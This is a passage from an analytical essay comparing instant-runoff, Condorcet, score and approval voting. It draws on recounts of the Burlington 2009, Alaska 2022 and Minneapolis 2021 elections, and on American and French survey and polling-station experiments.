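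FairVote quotes the Institute's finding that IRV is "not susceptible" to bullet voting or burial. For voters trying to help their first choice, this follows from IRV's rules. The more important question is how often compromise helps voters, and the evidence on that comes from the seven elections in 182. Deshpande and colleagues add that in most of their 110 elections, a losing candidate's best route to victory was to gain more votes, not to help or hurt a third candidate.

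The American studies agree partly because they use the same ballots. Fox and Bruyns took their American data from a FairVote archive, as did Todd and Volić, and David McCune worked on both the study of 182 elections and the Institute's study. Evidence from other countries is therefore more useful than another American recount. The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos analysed almost 200 foreign IRV races. According to his paper's abstract, posted on the Election Law Blog, he too found that a Condorcet winner nearly always exists and that IRV nearly always elects that candidate.

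### Ballots cast for a different count

Voters knew these ballots would be counted by IRV, and the campaigns were designed for IRV too. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that people might have voted differently under a points system. Under the Borda count or a Condorcet method, some would probably have ranked a strong rival insincerely low or left that rival off the ballot. A recount under those rules therefore tests them on ballots that are probably more sincere than the ones voters would cast under them.

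Short ballots may bias the results in IRV's favour. Simulations by McCune and colleagues suggested that moderates lose many of their head-to-head victories when distant voters leave them off the ballot. If this happens in real elections, some center squeezes will not show up in a recount, because the eliminated moderate will not appear to be the Condorcet winner.

Many of the races also had a clear winner under any rule. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) recounted 521 elections and found that methods disagree more often as an election gets closer to a tie. A low average rate of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how often methods disagree in close races with three strong candidates.

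The American sample contains few such races between parties. New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland supplied 120 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, and New York's were party primaries. A center squeeze is more likely when parties compete for a state or a divided city. Both Condorcet failures occurred in contests between parties. If more states adopt IRV for partisan elections, the failure rate could rise well above 1 per cent. In a passage FairVote quotes, the Institute's researchers also say it is unclear how often IRV would miss the Condorcet winner if more places adopted it.

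The Scottish elections are competitive, but they differ from single-winner elections because most of them filled several council seats at once. Parties often nominate more than one candidate, and their supporters may rank those candidates differently. Brubach (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, found spoilers in 49 of 999 Scottish elections under the official counting rule. The paper defines a spoiler as a loser whose removal would change any of the winners, so this rate of 4.9 per cent is not comparable with the American 1.6 per cent. The Institute's researchers tried to make the Scottish ballots more like single-winner ones by keeping only one candidate from each party. They used eight ways of choosing that candidate, but none can show how people would have voted if each party had nominated only one.

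Recounts of ranked ballots can't show who would have won under score voting, because rankings contain no scores. Researchers would have to invent the scores, and small differences in them can change the winner. In one of Fox and Bruyns's examples, the 2022 election for Alaska's House District 6, Sarah Vance won with a majority of first choices, 4,960 out of 9,519. Louis Flora had 4,208 and Ginger Bryant had 351. About 60 per cent of the voters ranked only one candidate.

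Suppose every voter gives their first choice 5 points, and those who ranked more than one candidate give their second choice 4 and the remaining candidate 0. If voters who ranked only one candidate give the other two nothing, Vance wins under score voting by 26,492 points to Flora's 24,720. If they give each of the other two 1 point, Flora wins by 28,752 to 28,325. Nobody can tell from the ballots which assumption is closer to what those voters would have done.

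## Elections in which the method decided the winner

### Burlington, 2009

The mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, in March 2009 was one of the two American races in which recounts found that IRV had passed over a Condorcet winner. Kurt Wright, a Republican, led with 2,951 first choices. Bob Kiss, the Progressive mayor, had 2,585, the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,063 and Dan Smith, an independent, had 1,306. IRV first eliminated Smith and a handful of minor candidates. Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, used the city clerk's files to work out how the remaining ballots ranked the last three:

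| First of the three | Montroll second | Kiss second | Wright second | Nobody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 1,510 | 495 | – | 1,289 | 3,294 |
| Kiss | 2,043 | – | 370 | 568 | 2,981 |
| Montroll | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

Montroll was now last and was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061. The count never used the second choices of Wright's supporters. Among those with a preference between Montroll and Kiss, most preferred Montroll. One-on-one, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664. The same ballots elect Wright under plurality, Kiss under IRV and Montroll under a Condorcet method.

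In the 2009 Burlington election, IRV prevented a win by Wright, who would have lost to either Kiss or Montroll one-on-one. But Wright was still a spoiler under IRV, because recounting the ballots without him makes Montroll the winner instead of Kiss. Three days after the election, Bouricius (2009) wrote in *Some Analysis of the 2009 Burlington IRV Election* that IRV had clearly worked as intended to avoid a spoiler. He reported a recount without Kiss, in which Montroll beat Wright, but did not report one without Wright.

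Wright's supporters had the most reason to regret their rankings. If 371 of the 1,510 Wright voters who ranked Montroll second had ranked him first, Wright would have been eliminated with 2,923 votes, behind Montroll with 2,925 and Kiss with 2,981. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss, whom these voters liked least.

Kiss could also have lost the election by gaining support. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, suppose that 450 voters who ranked only Wright, and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second, had voted for Kiss alone. On Bristow-Johnson's figures, Kiss would have had 3,731 votes, Montroll 2,554 and Wright 2,544. Wright would then have been eliminated, with 1,510 of his ballots going to Montroll and 195 to Kiss, so Montroll would have won by 4,064 to 3,926.

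Bristow-Johnson adds that Montroll would have won by one vote if 741 of Wright's supporters had stayed home: 587 who ranked Montroll second and 154 who ranked only Wright. This is not quite a no-show paradox, because the 154 expressed no preference between Montroll and Kiss. The Wright supporters who ranked Montroll second could not have made him win by staying home by themselves. Wright would have finished last only if at least 741 of his supporters had stayed home, but if more than 587 of those had ranked Montroll second, Montroll would no longer have beaten Kiss.

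Bristow-Johnson also argues that the result violated one person, one vote, because the 3,476 voters who preferred Kiss to Montroll counted for more than the 4,064 who preferred Montroll. That claim goes too far, since no ballot counted for more than one candidate in any round. A better objection is that IRV counted the second choices of Montroll's supporters but not those of Wright's.

### Alaska, August and November 2022

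Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 was its first statewide election under IRV. A Democrat, Mary Peltola, faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, the 2008 vice-presidential candidate. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, gives the rankings:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody else | Total |
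|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich went out first, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Yet Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. (In their survey of 182 elections, Graham-Squire and McCune put his win over Peltola at 93,052 to 79,558, but the ballots in their own table add up to 87,888 to 79,446.)

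Palin would have lost to either rival one-on-one, but her candidacy made Peltola the winner instead of Begich. She would have been a spoiler under plurality too, because Peltola led on first choices with Palin in the race but would have trailed Begich without her.

Some of Palin's supporters would have done better by not voting. If 5,400 of those who ranked Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Palin would have had 53,573 votes, 237 fewer than Begich, and would have been eliminated instead of him. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 82,459 to 79,451. He would also have won if any other number of these voters from 5,164 to 8,407 had stayed home.

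Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) also show in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* that Peltola could have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola 87,859 to 85,451.

A far simpler tactic would have been for just 2,582 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second to swap the two, which would have made Begich the winner. In their survey, Graham-Squire and McCune say this is the only election in which they think voters could have known to compromise, because Palin was so divisive that her supporters could probably foresee that she would lose to Peltola.

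Those voters could choose again in November, when the same three candidates ran along with a Libertarian, Chris Bye. The State of Alaska's *RCV Detailed Report* (2022) gives Peltola 128,755 first choices, Palin 68,330, Begich 62,505 and Bye 4,999. Bye was eliminated first, then Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 137,263 to 112,471. Few of Palin's supporters had moved to Begich, even though the August result was a better guide than any poll.

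This time, however, moving would not have helped them. On Clelland's figures, Peltola would have beaten Begich by 133,493 to 107,440, so she was the Condorcet winner. About 76,000 more people voted than in August, and fewer crossed party lines. The share of transferred Begich ballots that went to Peltola fell from 36 per cent in August to 15 per cent in November, and the share of Peltola's supporters who ranked Begich second fell from 63 to 42 per cent.

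### Minneapolis, 2021

Critics cannot say who should have won the 2021 council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, though they can for Burlington and Alaska. According to the City of Minneapolis' *2021 Council Ward 2 Round Results Summary*, Robin Worlobah, a democratic socialist, had 2,763 first choices, Yusra Arab of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party had 2,719, and the Green incumbent, Cam Gordon, had 2,508. After two weaker candidates were eliminated, Arab led with 3,236 votes to Worlobah's 2,879 and Gordon's 2,800. Gordon was eliminated next, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. A recount cut the margin from 19 votes to 13, according to the Star Tribune's *Robin Wonsley Worlobah once again declared winner after recount* (2021).

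Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, Arab would have beaten Gordon by about 225 votes, and Worlobah beat Arab, so the three form a cycle. Plurality and IRV elect Worlobah, while the Borda count elects Arab. Bucklin voting, which here adds each candidate's second choices to their first choices, gives Arab 5,125 votes, Gordon 5,007 and Worlobah 4,812. The IRV winner is last by this count, but McCune and Wilson warn against making much of that, because in a cycle each candidate is likely to be the weakest by some measure.

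The candidates were so close that Arab would have won if 80 of the voters who ranked her first and Gordon second had swapped the two. Worlobah would then have been eliminated by one vote, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 4,244 to 4,179.

McCune and McCune also found that Arab wins if one counts the ward in two parts:

| Part of the ward | First out | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Precincts 1 and 5 | Worlobah | Arab 944, Gordon 939 |
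| The other nine precincts | Gordon | Arab 3,153, Worlobah 3,141 |
| Whole ward | Gordon | Worlobah 4,056, Arab 4,037 |

When precincts 1 and 5 are counted alone, Arab's opponent in the final round is Gordon, whom she can beat. In the whole ward her opponent is Worlobah, who does better against her in those two precincts than in the rest. Under plurality or score voting, a candidate cannot win both parts of a ward and lose the whole, because the candidate with the most votes or points in each part also has the most in total.

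### Two plurality leads that IRV reversed

Some reversals of a plurality lead are easy to explain, as in Pierce County's 2008 race for county executive. *2008 Pierce County Executive election* gives the first count as 105,057 for Shawn Bunney, a Republican; 79,235 for Pat McCarthy and 69,052 for Calvin Goings, both Democrats; and 45,330 for Mike Lonergan. Bunney still led by more than 26,000 votes after Lonergan was eliminated. When Goings was eliminated, 44,138 of his ballots went to McCarthy and only 13,602 to Bunney, and McCarthy won.

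Goings would have beaten Bunney too, by 136,929 to 131,020. Plurality would thus have elected Bunney because the two Democrats split the vote, although either would have beaten him one-on-one. If the parties had held primaries, only one Democrat would have been on the general election ballot. FairVote's *Don't let critics scapegoat ranked choice* argues that McCarthy would probably have been ahead under a traditional primary and run-off as well.

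The 2018 contest for Maine's second congressional district was much closer. In the official count, the Republican incumbent, Bruce Poliquin, led the Democrat, Jared Golden, by 134,184 first choices to 132,013. Two independents, Tiffany Bond and William Hoar, had 16,552 and 6,875. After they were eliminated, 10,427 of their ballots went to Golden, 4,747 went to Poliquin, and the other 8,253 counted for neither. Golden won by 142,440 to 138,931, and his final total equalled 49.2 per cent of the ballots in the first count.

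Poliquin would have won under plurality if everyone had voted for their first choice. But Golden was only 2,171 votes behind, and the transfers gave him a net gain of 5,680. Golden would also have won under plurality if about two in five of the independents' supporters who ranked a major candidate had voted for that candidate instead, split between the two men as the transfers were.

### Nader and Florida, 2000

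Supporters of a minor candidate do not always vote for a major one instead, even when the race is close. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes (2,912,790 to Al Gore's 2,912,253). Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, received 97,488 votes there.

Florida's ballots recorded no second choices, so the evidence that Nader cost Gore the election is indirect. In national exit polls, a little under half of Nader's voters said they would have chosen Gore in a two-way race, and about a fifth said Bush. Most of the rest said they would not have voted. If Nader's Florida voters were similar, Gore would have gained about 25,000 votes on Bush.

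In a 2007 study, the political scientists Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis used records of about three million Florida ballots to estimate the party leanings of Nader's voters from their choices for other offices. They concluded that at least 40 per cent of those voters would have preferred Bush, had they turned out in a race without Nader. That makes Nader's voters much less Democratic than many people assume. But with a 60 to 40 split, Gore would still have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush if all of them had voted, and he would have won even if only 3 per cent had.

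Nader was therefore almost certainly a spoiler, but the margin was only 537 votes, so other factors were almost certainly decisive too. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated that a confusing ballot layout in Palm Beach County led more than 2,000 Democrats to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake. IRV would probably have elected Gore, although it would also have transferred votes from Buchanan and the Libertarian candidate, which leaned towards Bush.

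### Short ballots and different campaigns

Except for Florida, these comparisons take the rankings at face value, with unranked candidates tied for last, and many voters ranked only one candidate. To see how much this matters, one can ask how lopsided the missing preferences would have to be to reverse a result:

| Recorded result | Lead | Voters who ranked only the third candidate | Share of them the loser would need | Loser's share among the third candidate's other supporters |
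|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll over Kiss (Burlington) | 588 | 1,289 | 73% | 25% |
| Begich over Peltola (Alaska, August) | 8,408 | 21,272 | 70% | 10% |
| McCarthy over Bunney (Pierce County) | 4,054 | 19,687 | 60% | 24% |
| Gordon over Worlobah (Minneapolis) | 73 | 1,572 | 52% | 45% |

Voters who rank only one candidate may well differ from those who rank more, but in the first three elections they would have to differ a great deal to change the conclusion. Palin's single-choice voters would have had to favour the Democrat by more than two to one, whereas her other supporters favoured the Republican by nine to one. In Alaska's November election, Peltola would have beaten Begich even if all of Palin's single-choice voters had preferred him.

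The Minneapolis cycle is much weaker. If 823 of the 1,572 voters who ranked only Arab had preferred Worlobah to Gordon, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner. The city's limit of three rankings also kept some voters from ranking all five candidates. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls Oakland's school board race a "cleaner" example of a cycle because voters there could rank all the candidates.

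A different rule might also have changed the campaign, and in some of these races the likely changes make the voting method look less decisive. Wright would have won Burlington under plurality if Kiss's and Montroll's supporters had still split their votes, but Kiss needed only 367 more first choices to overtake him. In a separate run-off between the top two, Kiss would have faced Wright and presumably beaten him, as he did under IRV.

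In Alaska, party primaries would have put only one Republican on the general election ballot. Palin led Begich on first choices, so she might well have been the nominee, and she would then have lost to Peltola. The special election is therefore good evidence that a Condorcet method could have produced a different winner from IRV, but much weaker evidence that Alaska's switch to IRV changed who won.

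### Why the score winner is unknown

As in Alaska's House District 6, a recount under score voting requires assumed scores. Suppose voters had scored only the final three candidates, from 0 to 5, giving 5 to their first choice and 0 to their last choice and any candidate they did not rank. The totals would then depend on how many points they gave their second choice.

| Election | Second choices get 1 point | Second choices get 2 points |
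|---|---|---|
| Burlington | **Wright 17,607**, Kiss 16,732, Montroll 16,323 | **Montroll 19,876**, Wright 18,744, Kiss 18,559 |
| Alaska, August | **Peltola 398,114**, Begich 350,506, Palin 326,563 | **Begich 431,962**, Peltola 417,233, Palin 358,261 |
| Minneapolis | **Arab 18,069**, Worlobah 16,328, Gordon 16,207 | **Arab 19,958**, Gordon 18,414, Worlobah 18,261 |

Under score voting, a one-point difference in the scores voters give their second choices changes the winner in Burlington and Alaska. In Alaska, Begich overtakes Peltola once voters give their second choices an average of about 1.8 points. In the November rerun he would have needed an average of about 3.8, so Peltola would very probably have won that election under score voting too.

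Arab wins in Minneapolis however many points second choices get, as long as they all get the same number. Real voters would score their second choices differently. If the 27,053 Begich supporters who ranked Palin second had each given her 4 points, and all other second choices had received 1, Palin would have won the August election in Alaska with 407,722 points to Peltola's 398,114, although a majority preferred each of her rivals to her. The ranked ballots also did not allow ties for first place, so they cannot show whether some Republicans might have given both Begich and Palin a 5.

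Clelland tried to narrow the possible outcomes under approval voting by looking at how people have used it elsewhere. If the same share of each candidate's supporters had approved their second choice, Begich would have needed that share to be about 35 per cent of those who ranked a second choice in order to win. Clelland puts this threshold at 1.36 approvals per ballot, but that seems to leave out the 56,309 people who ranked only one candidate. Including them lowers it to about 1.25. In six St. Louis primaries with three candidates, voters approved an average of 1.1 or 1.2. Clelland concludes that Peltola would probably have won under approval voting, though the corrected threshold makes this less certain.

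Clelland is more confident about STAR, because Begich would have beaten either rival in its run-off and so needed only a top-two finish on points, an advantage he would not have had under ordinary score voting. Campaigners for STAR do not claim to know who would have won in Burlington either. Equal Vote's *What the heck happened in Burlington?* argues that the public's scores would have justified either outcome.

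## Experiments in which the same people vote by several methods

Researchers have to ask people how they would score candidates. Some set up trial ballot boxes beside the real ones on election day. Others survey the public shortly before an election. A few hold laboratory elections with imaginary candidates and pay volunteers according to who wins.

Trials at polling stations reach people who have just voted, but only volunteers take part. Surveys can recruit a more representative sample, but the answers have no consequences. In laboratory elections, the results do affect the participants, but the politics aren't real. In the trials and surveys, the parties had also chosen their candidates and campaigned under the official rule, not the one being tested.

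### An American survey in 2016

*Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct comparison of plurality, IRV and score voting. Between 3 November 2016 and noon on the day of the US presidential election, a polling company surveyed a panel of American adults, 2,347 of whom gave usable answers. Each person voted by four methods in random order: naming one candidate, approving as many as they liked, scoring each from 0 to 5, and ranking their top three. Finally, they rated from 0 to 5 how much they honestly wanted each candidate to be elected, regardless of the candidate's chances.

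About half the respondents, chosen at random, saw the four best-known candidates in the actual race: Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. Clinton won under all four methods. The others saw a list of nine, which added Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who had lost in the party primaries, Michael Bloomberg, who had decided not to run, and two minor candidates. These are the results for the leading four of the nine:

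| Candidate | Plurality | IRV, last three | Approval | Average score | Average honest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 31.4% | 33% | 39.8% | 2.32 | 2.11 |
| Trump | 27.8% | 39% | 33.7% | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Sanders | 20.0% | 28% | 39.3% | 2.72 | 2.35 |
| Cruz | 9.7% | out | 21.5% | 1.93 | 1.53 |

Sanders won clearly under score voting. Clinton won under plurality and IRV. In the last IRV round, after Sanders was eliminated, she beat Trump by 54 to 46. Under approval voting she led Sanders by half a percentage point, but when the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their data, she won the approval vote in only 60 per cent of them, so the approval result was effectively a tie.

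Sanders gained most from approval voting because he had support on both sides. Of the people who approved of Clinton, 52 per cent also approved of Sanders. Of those who approved of Trump, 13 per cent also approved of Sanders, but only 5 per cent approved of Clinton.

Writing in ProMarket, the researchers partly blame vote-splitting for Clinton's victory under IRV. The honest ratings support this explanation. Converted to rankings, they make Sanders the Condorcet winner, and he would beat Clinton 54 to 46. But IRV eliminates him in third place with 31 per cent, just behind Trump's 34 and Clinton's 35.

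The ranked ballots that people actually cast give a different result from the ratings. On those ballots, Clinton would beat Sanders by 51 to 49 and is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet method would have elected her too. One possible reason for the difference is that the ratings comparison leaves out everyone who rated the two equally. On the ranked ballot, those people had to rank one above the other, and more of them may have chosen Clinton. A margin of 51 to 49 in a sample of 1,188 could also be chance.

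Sanders's win is therefore good evidence that score voting and IRV can elect different candidates when the same people vote, but much weaker evidence about who would have become president. Sanders had already lost the Democratic primary, and Republicans had not spent the autumn attacking him. Under another rule, the parties might also have nominated different people. Igersheim and colleagues accept that the survey cannot show what would have happened in a campaign under another rule, but they recommend that the United States adopt approval or score voting.

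One of the four authors, Aaron Hamlin, worked for the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting and designed and commissioned the survey. The questions look fair, and the paper includes results that don't help the Center's cause. For example, respondents were more likely to say they would take part in an election under plurality than under any of the alternatives.

### Whether scores change when candidates are added

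Score voting avoids spoilers only if voters' scores stay fixed. The two lists allow a test of this, because chance alone decided who saw which:

| Candidate | Approval, four candidates | Approval, nine | Average score, four candidates | Average score, nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50.1% | 39.8% | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| Trump | 42.0% | 33.7% | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Johnson | 20.7% | 12.2% | 1.59 | 1.50 |
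| Stein | 11.5% | 5.1% | 1.30 | 1.21 |

The scores hardly changed, but all four candidates lost approvals. Igersheim and colleagues describe these losses as similar, which is roughly true in percentage points, but Stein lost more than half of her approvals and Clinton about a fifth. Approval voting is vulnerable to such losses because many people approve only one candidate and drop that candidate if a new favourite appears on the list.

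The stability of the scores is encouraging for score voting, but the test was easy. Clinton and Trump were on both lists, so most respondents already had somebody to put near the top of the scale and somebody to put at the bottom. In the earlier example of a spoiler under score voting, the candidate everybody liked least withdrew, and the majority liked the remaining two almost equally. A survey could test that case by asking some people to score Clinton, Sanders and Trump, and others to score only Clinton and Sanders. Democrats who would give Clinton a 4 with Trump on the list might give her a 0 without him, or they might still give her a 4.

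### Trials at French polling stations

French researchers have tested alternative ballots at every presidential election from 2002 to 2022. The first trial used approval voting. In 2007 some voters also graded the candidates from 0 to 2. *Expérimentation du vote par note et du vote par approbation* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2007), a report for a government research centre, describes that trial. If no candidate wins a majority in the first round of a French presidential election, the top two go through to a second. The first-round ballot is the same as a plurality ballot, but voters may use it differently because they are choosing finalists.

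The 2012 trial, which used different grading scales in different towns, is the best documented. The researchers wrote to residents and held public meetings beforehand, then invited all 4,319 people who voted at five polling stations in Strasbourg, Saint-Étienne and the small town of Louvigny to vote again on experimental ballots. Of these, 2,340 took part, each using both approval voting and their town's grading scale.

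The table shows where the main candidates finished, after weighting to match the national vote. The figures come from *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014).

| Candidate | Official first round | Approval | Grades −1 to 1 | Grades 0 to 2 | Grades 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
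| Marine Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| François Bayrou | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva Joly | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Hollande, who won the real election, won under every rule. The biggest changes in rank were for Le Pen, on the far right, who fell from third to as low as eighth, and the centrist Bayrou, who rose from fifth to second or third.

Baujard and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings for and against, from "inclusive" ones, whom many people like but may not put first. Among people who voted for someone else in the official election, 33 per cent approved of Bayrou, 31 per cent of Mélenchon and 30 per cent of Hollande, but only 19 per cent of Sarkozy and 12 per cent of Le Pen. A ballot on which voters can name only one candidate favours exclusive candidates because it does not record other voters'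 dislike of them.

An inclusive candidate does not have to be a moderate. Mélenchon, on the radical left, gained about as much as Bayrou. Grading also did not clearly favour the Condorcet winner, whom Baujard and colleagues presume to have been Bayrou. Hollande beat him on every scale, although only by 0.94 to 0.92 on the scale from 0 to 2.

These results depend heavily on the weighting, because the volunteers were not representative of the country. Of those who said how they had officially voted, 41 per cent had chosen Hollande, compared with 33 per cent of all voters at the same polling stations and 29 per cent nationally. The researchers used only the ballots of the 1,294 people who gave their official vote, and weighted each ballot according to that vote. In Strasbourg, a Le Pen voter's ballot counted 4.67 times and a Joly voter's 0.29 times, a 16-fold difference.

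Weighting can correct the share of Le Pen voters in the sample, but not for differences between those who take part and those who don't. Voters who stay behind to help researchers test a new ballot may well be more open to other candidates than those who go straight home. If so, the trials exaggerate how much support crosses party lines.

### The representative survey of 2022

The researchers avoided some of these problems in 2022 by adding an online survey, which Lebon, Baujard and colleagues describe in *Dataset Description*. In the survey, 1,972 people from a representative sample of the French population used approval voting between 1 and 10 April. Of these, 1,002 also graded the candidates from −1 to 4, and the other 970 tried majority judgment, Balinski and Laraki's method of comparing median grades.

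Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025) found in *2022 French Presidential Election* that the same candidate would have won under the official system and all three alternatives. A separate trial with volunteers at polling stations pointed to the same winner. The researchers again worked in Strasbourg that year, on the day of the first round (Igersheim, 2022, *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg*).

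In the survey, two of the three alternative rules also ranked the candidates in much the same order as the official vote, unlike in the earlier trials. Baujard and colleagues attribute this to a change in how French voters see the candidates. They may be right, but recruitment also changed. The use of volunteers could have caused some of the differences in ranking in earlier years, and a representative survey in 2012 might have found smaller ones.

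The 2012 trial and the 2022 survey compared score voting with France's two-round system. They did not include IRV, so they provide little evidence on whether score voting would elect better candidates than IRV.

Whether the rule changes the winner probably depends on the country's parties and voters as well as on the rule. In *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections*, Lachat and Laslier (2024) use election surveys from many countries in which people rated the parties. They apply different rules to the same ratings, count how often the winners differ, and look for links with features such as polarization and the number of parties. This isolates a rule's mechanical effect, which comes from the count alone, and leaves out its psychological effect, which is how the rule changes what people put on their ballots. The American survey may show the psychological effect, since respondents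 favoured Sanders over Clinton in their ratings but not in their rankings.

### Negative grades and little-known candidates

In the 2012 trial, the candidates finished in a different order on the scale from −1 to 1 than on the scale from 0 to 2. On the first scale, 23 per cent of voters gave Le Pen the top grade and 57 per cent gave her the bottom one. Philippe Poutou, a minor far-left candidate, received the top grade from only 11 per cent but the bottom grade from only 40 per cent, so he finished ahead of her. On the scale from 0 to 2, her average was twice his.

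Part of that difference arose because the researchers counted a blank as 0, which is the middle grade on one scale and the lowest on the other. A candidate whom voters left blank therefore did better on the scale with a negative grade. The two scales were also used in different towns, with different voters.

The researchers removed both problems in 2017. At two polling stations in Strasbourg they handed out different ballots at random, and a blank always counted as the lowest grade. The table, from Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2021), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, gives average grades, with one point added to those from the negative scale:

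| Candidate | Grades 0 to 2 | Grades −1 to 1, plus one |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Benoît Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Emmanuel Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| François Asselineau | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The negative grade helped little-known candidates most. Voters who did not approve of Cheminade were often willing to give him a 0 when that was the lowest grade, but reluctant to give him a −1 when they could give a 0 instead. Most people who disapproved of Le Pen gave her the lowest grade, whether that was 0 or −1. A negative grade therefore helps obscure candidates more than it hurts divisive ones, although the obscure candidates here remained far from winning.

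Mélenchon came first on the scale from 0 to 2, but Hamon came first on the scale from −1 to 1. This change may partly be chance, because there were only about 250 ballots of each kind and Mélenchon also led on both four-grade scales the researchers tried. But Hamon's gain was so large that it is unlikely to be chance. In a close race, the choice of labels could decide who wins.

The volunteers were again unrepresentative. Le Pen's average score was below a tenth of the maximum, although she came second in the national election. The researchers wanted to compare ballots, not predict a result, so they did not weight these figures. Because the ballots were assigned at random, the comparison between scales is still sound for the people who took part.

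The length of the scale mattered less. In another town, Hérouville-Saint-Clair, voters randomly received a scale from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5. The main candidates' averages, as a share of the maximum, were nearly the same on both. The longer scale slightly helped the least-known candidates. Asselineau rose from 6 to 9 per cent and Cheminade from 6 to 8, apparently because some voters gave them a point or two without fear of electing them.

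### How people fill in a score ballot

Few of the people in these experiments used only the top and bottom scores, as strategic voters would. In Hérouville, 11.7 per cent of ballots on the 0-to-3 scale and 4.5 per cent on the 0-to-5 scale contained only these extreme scores. For the five main candidates alone, where strategy matters most, the shares were 18 and 8.7 per cent.

Individual scores are more extreme than whole ballots. In the American survey with nine candidates, 40 per cent of all scores were 0 and 12 per cent were 5. Much of this does not look like strategy, because the honest ratings were even more extreme, with 55 per cent at 0 and 12 per cent at 5. The labels may explain the difference, since 0 meant "Worse" on the score ballot but "Do not want this person elected" in the honest rating.

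French voters also seem to bring habits from school, where teachers mark from 0 to 20. Baujard and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the grades given on that scale in 2012 were 0 and only 3 per cent were 20. Two-thirds were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, so most voters had little need for 21 grades, and the researchers suggest that nine would suit them better. On 8.9 per cent of these ballots, the voter graded a candidate they disapproved of above one they approved of, compared with fewer than 4 per cent of ballots with three grades.

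Many people never give the top grade. In Hérouville, 83.5 per cent of voters used the full range of a 0 to 3 scale, but only 65 per cent used the full range of a 0 to 5 scale. Baujard and colleagues call this regrettable because voters who leave part of the scale unused have less influence than those who use all of it. Sylvain Spinelli, who leads a French association that campaigns for score voting, answers that such voters are choosing to abstain "just a bit". But he concedes that some may confuse voting with marking schoolwork, and those voters have not chosen to give up influence.

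About a third of the Hérouville voters did not use the full range of the longer scale, which casts doubt on simulations that stretch every ballot to the full scale. Simulations that copy utilities straight onto the ballot have the opposite problem, because most voters did use the whole range.

### Bullet votes

The way people use approval voting differs more between countries than between scales. In the 2016 survey, 74 per cent of Americans approved exactly one candidate when shown four, and 49 per cent did when shown nine. In the French trials from 2002 to 2017, which had 10 to 16 candidates, only 11 to 26 per cent of participants approved exactly one, and the average number approved was 2.2 to 3.2.

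Igersheim and colleagues suggest that the French are used to having several serious candidates in the first round, while Americans usually have two. Unfamiliarity with the minor candidates probably matters too, since a 2016 Gallup poll found that about two-thirds of Americans did not know who Johnson and Stein were. The low American figures fit the St. Louis primaries, where voters also approved few candidates.

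A minority of voters who approve more than one candidate can still change the result. Only 44 per cent of the Americans with the long list did so, but they brought Sanders from more than 11 points behind Clinton under plurality to a near tie under approval voting.

### Signs of strategy

Comparing each respondent's votes with their honest ratings in the American survey can reveal strategic voting. Under plurality, only 5.2 per cent of respondents with the long list voted for someone other than their highest-rated candidate. Under IRV, 4.4 per cent ranked someone else first. Of those who rated Sanders above Clinton, just 3.8 per cent voted for Clinton under plurality, although Sanders had much less support.

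Under approval voting, a strategic voter who expects a race between Clinton and Trump should approve exactly one of them. About 80 per cent did. Nearly all the others approved neither, which gave them no influence over that contest. Most of these ballots are both sincere and strategic, so we can't tell from them which motive the voters had.

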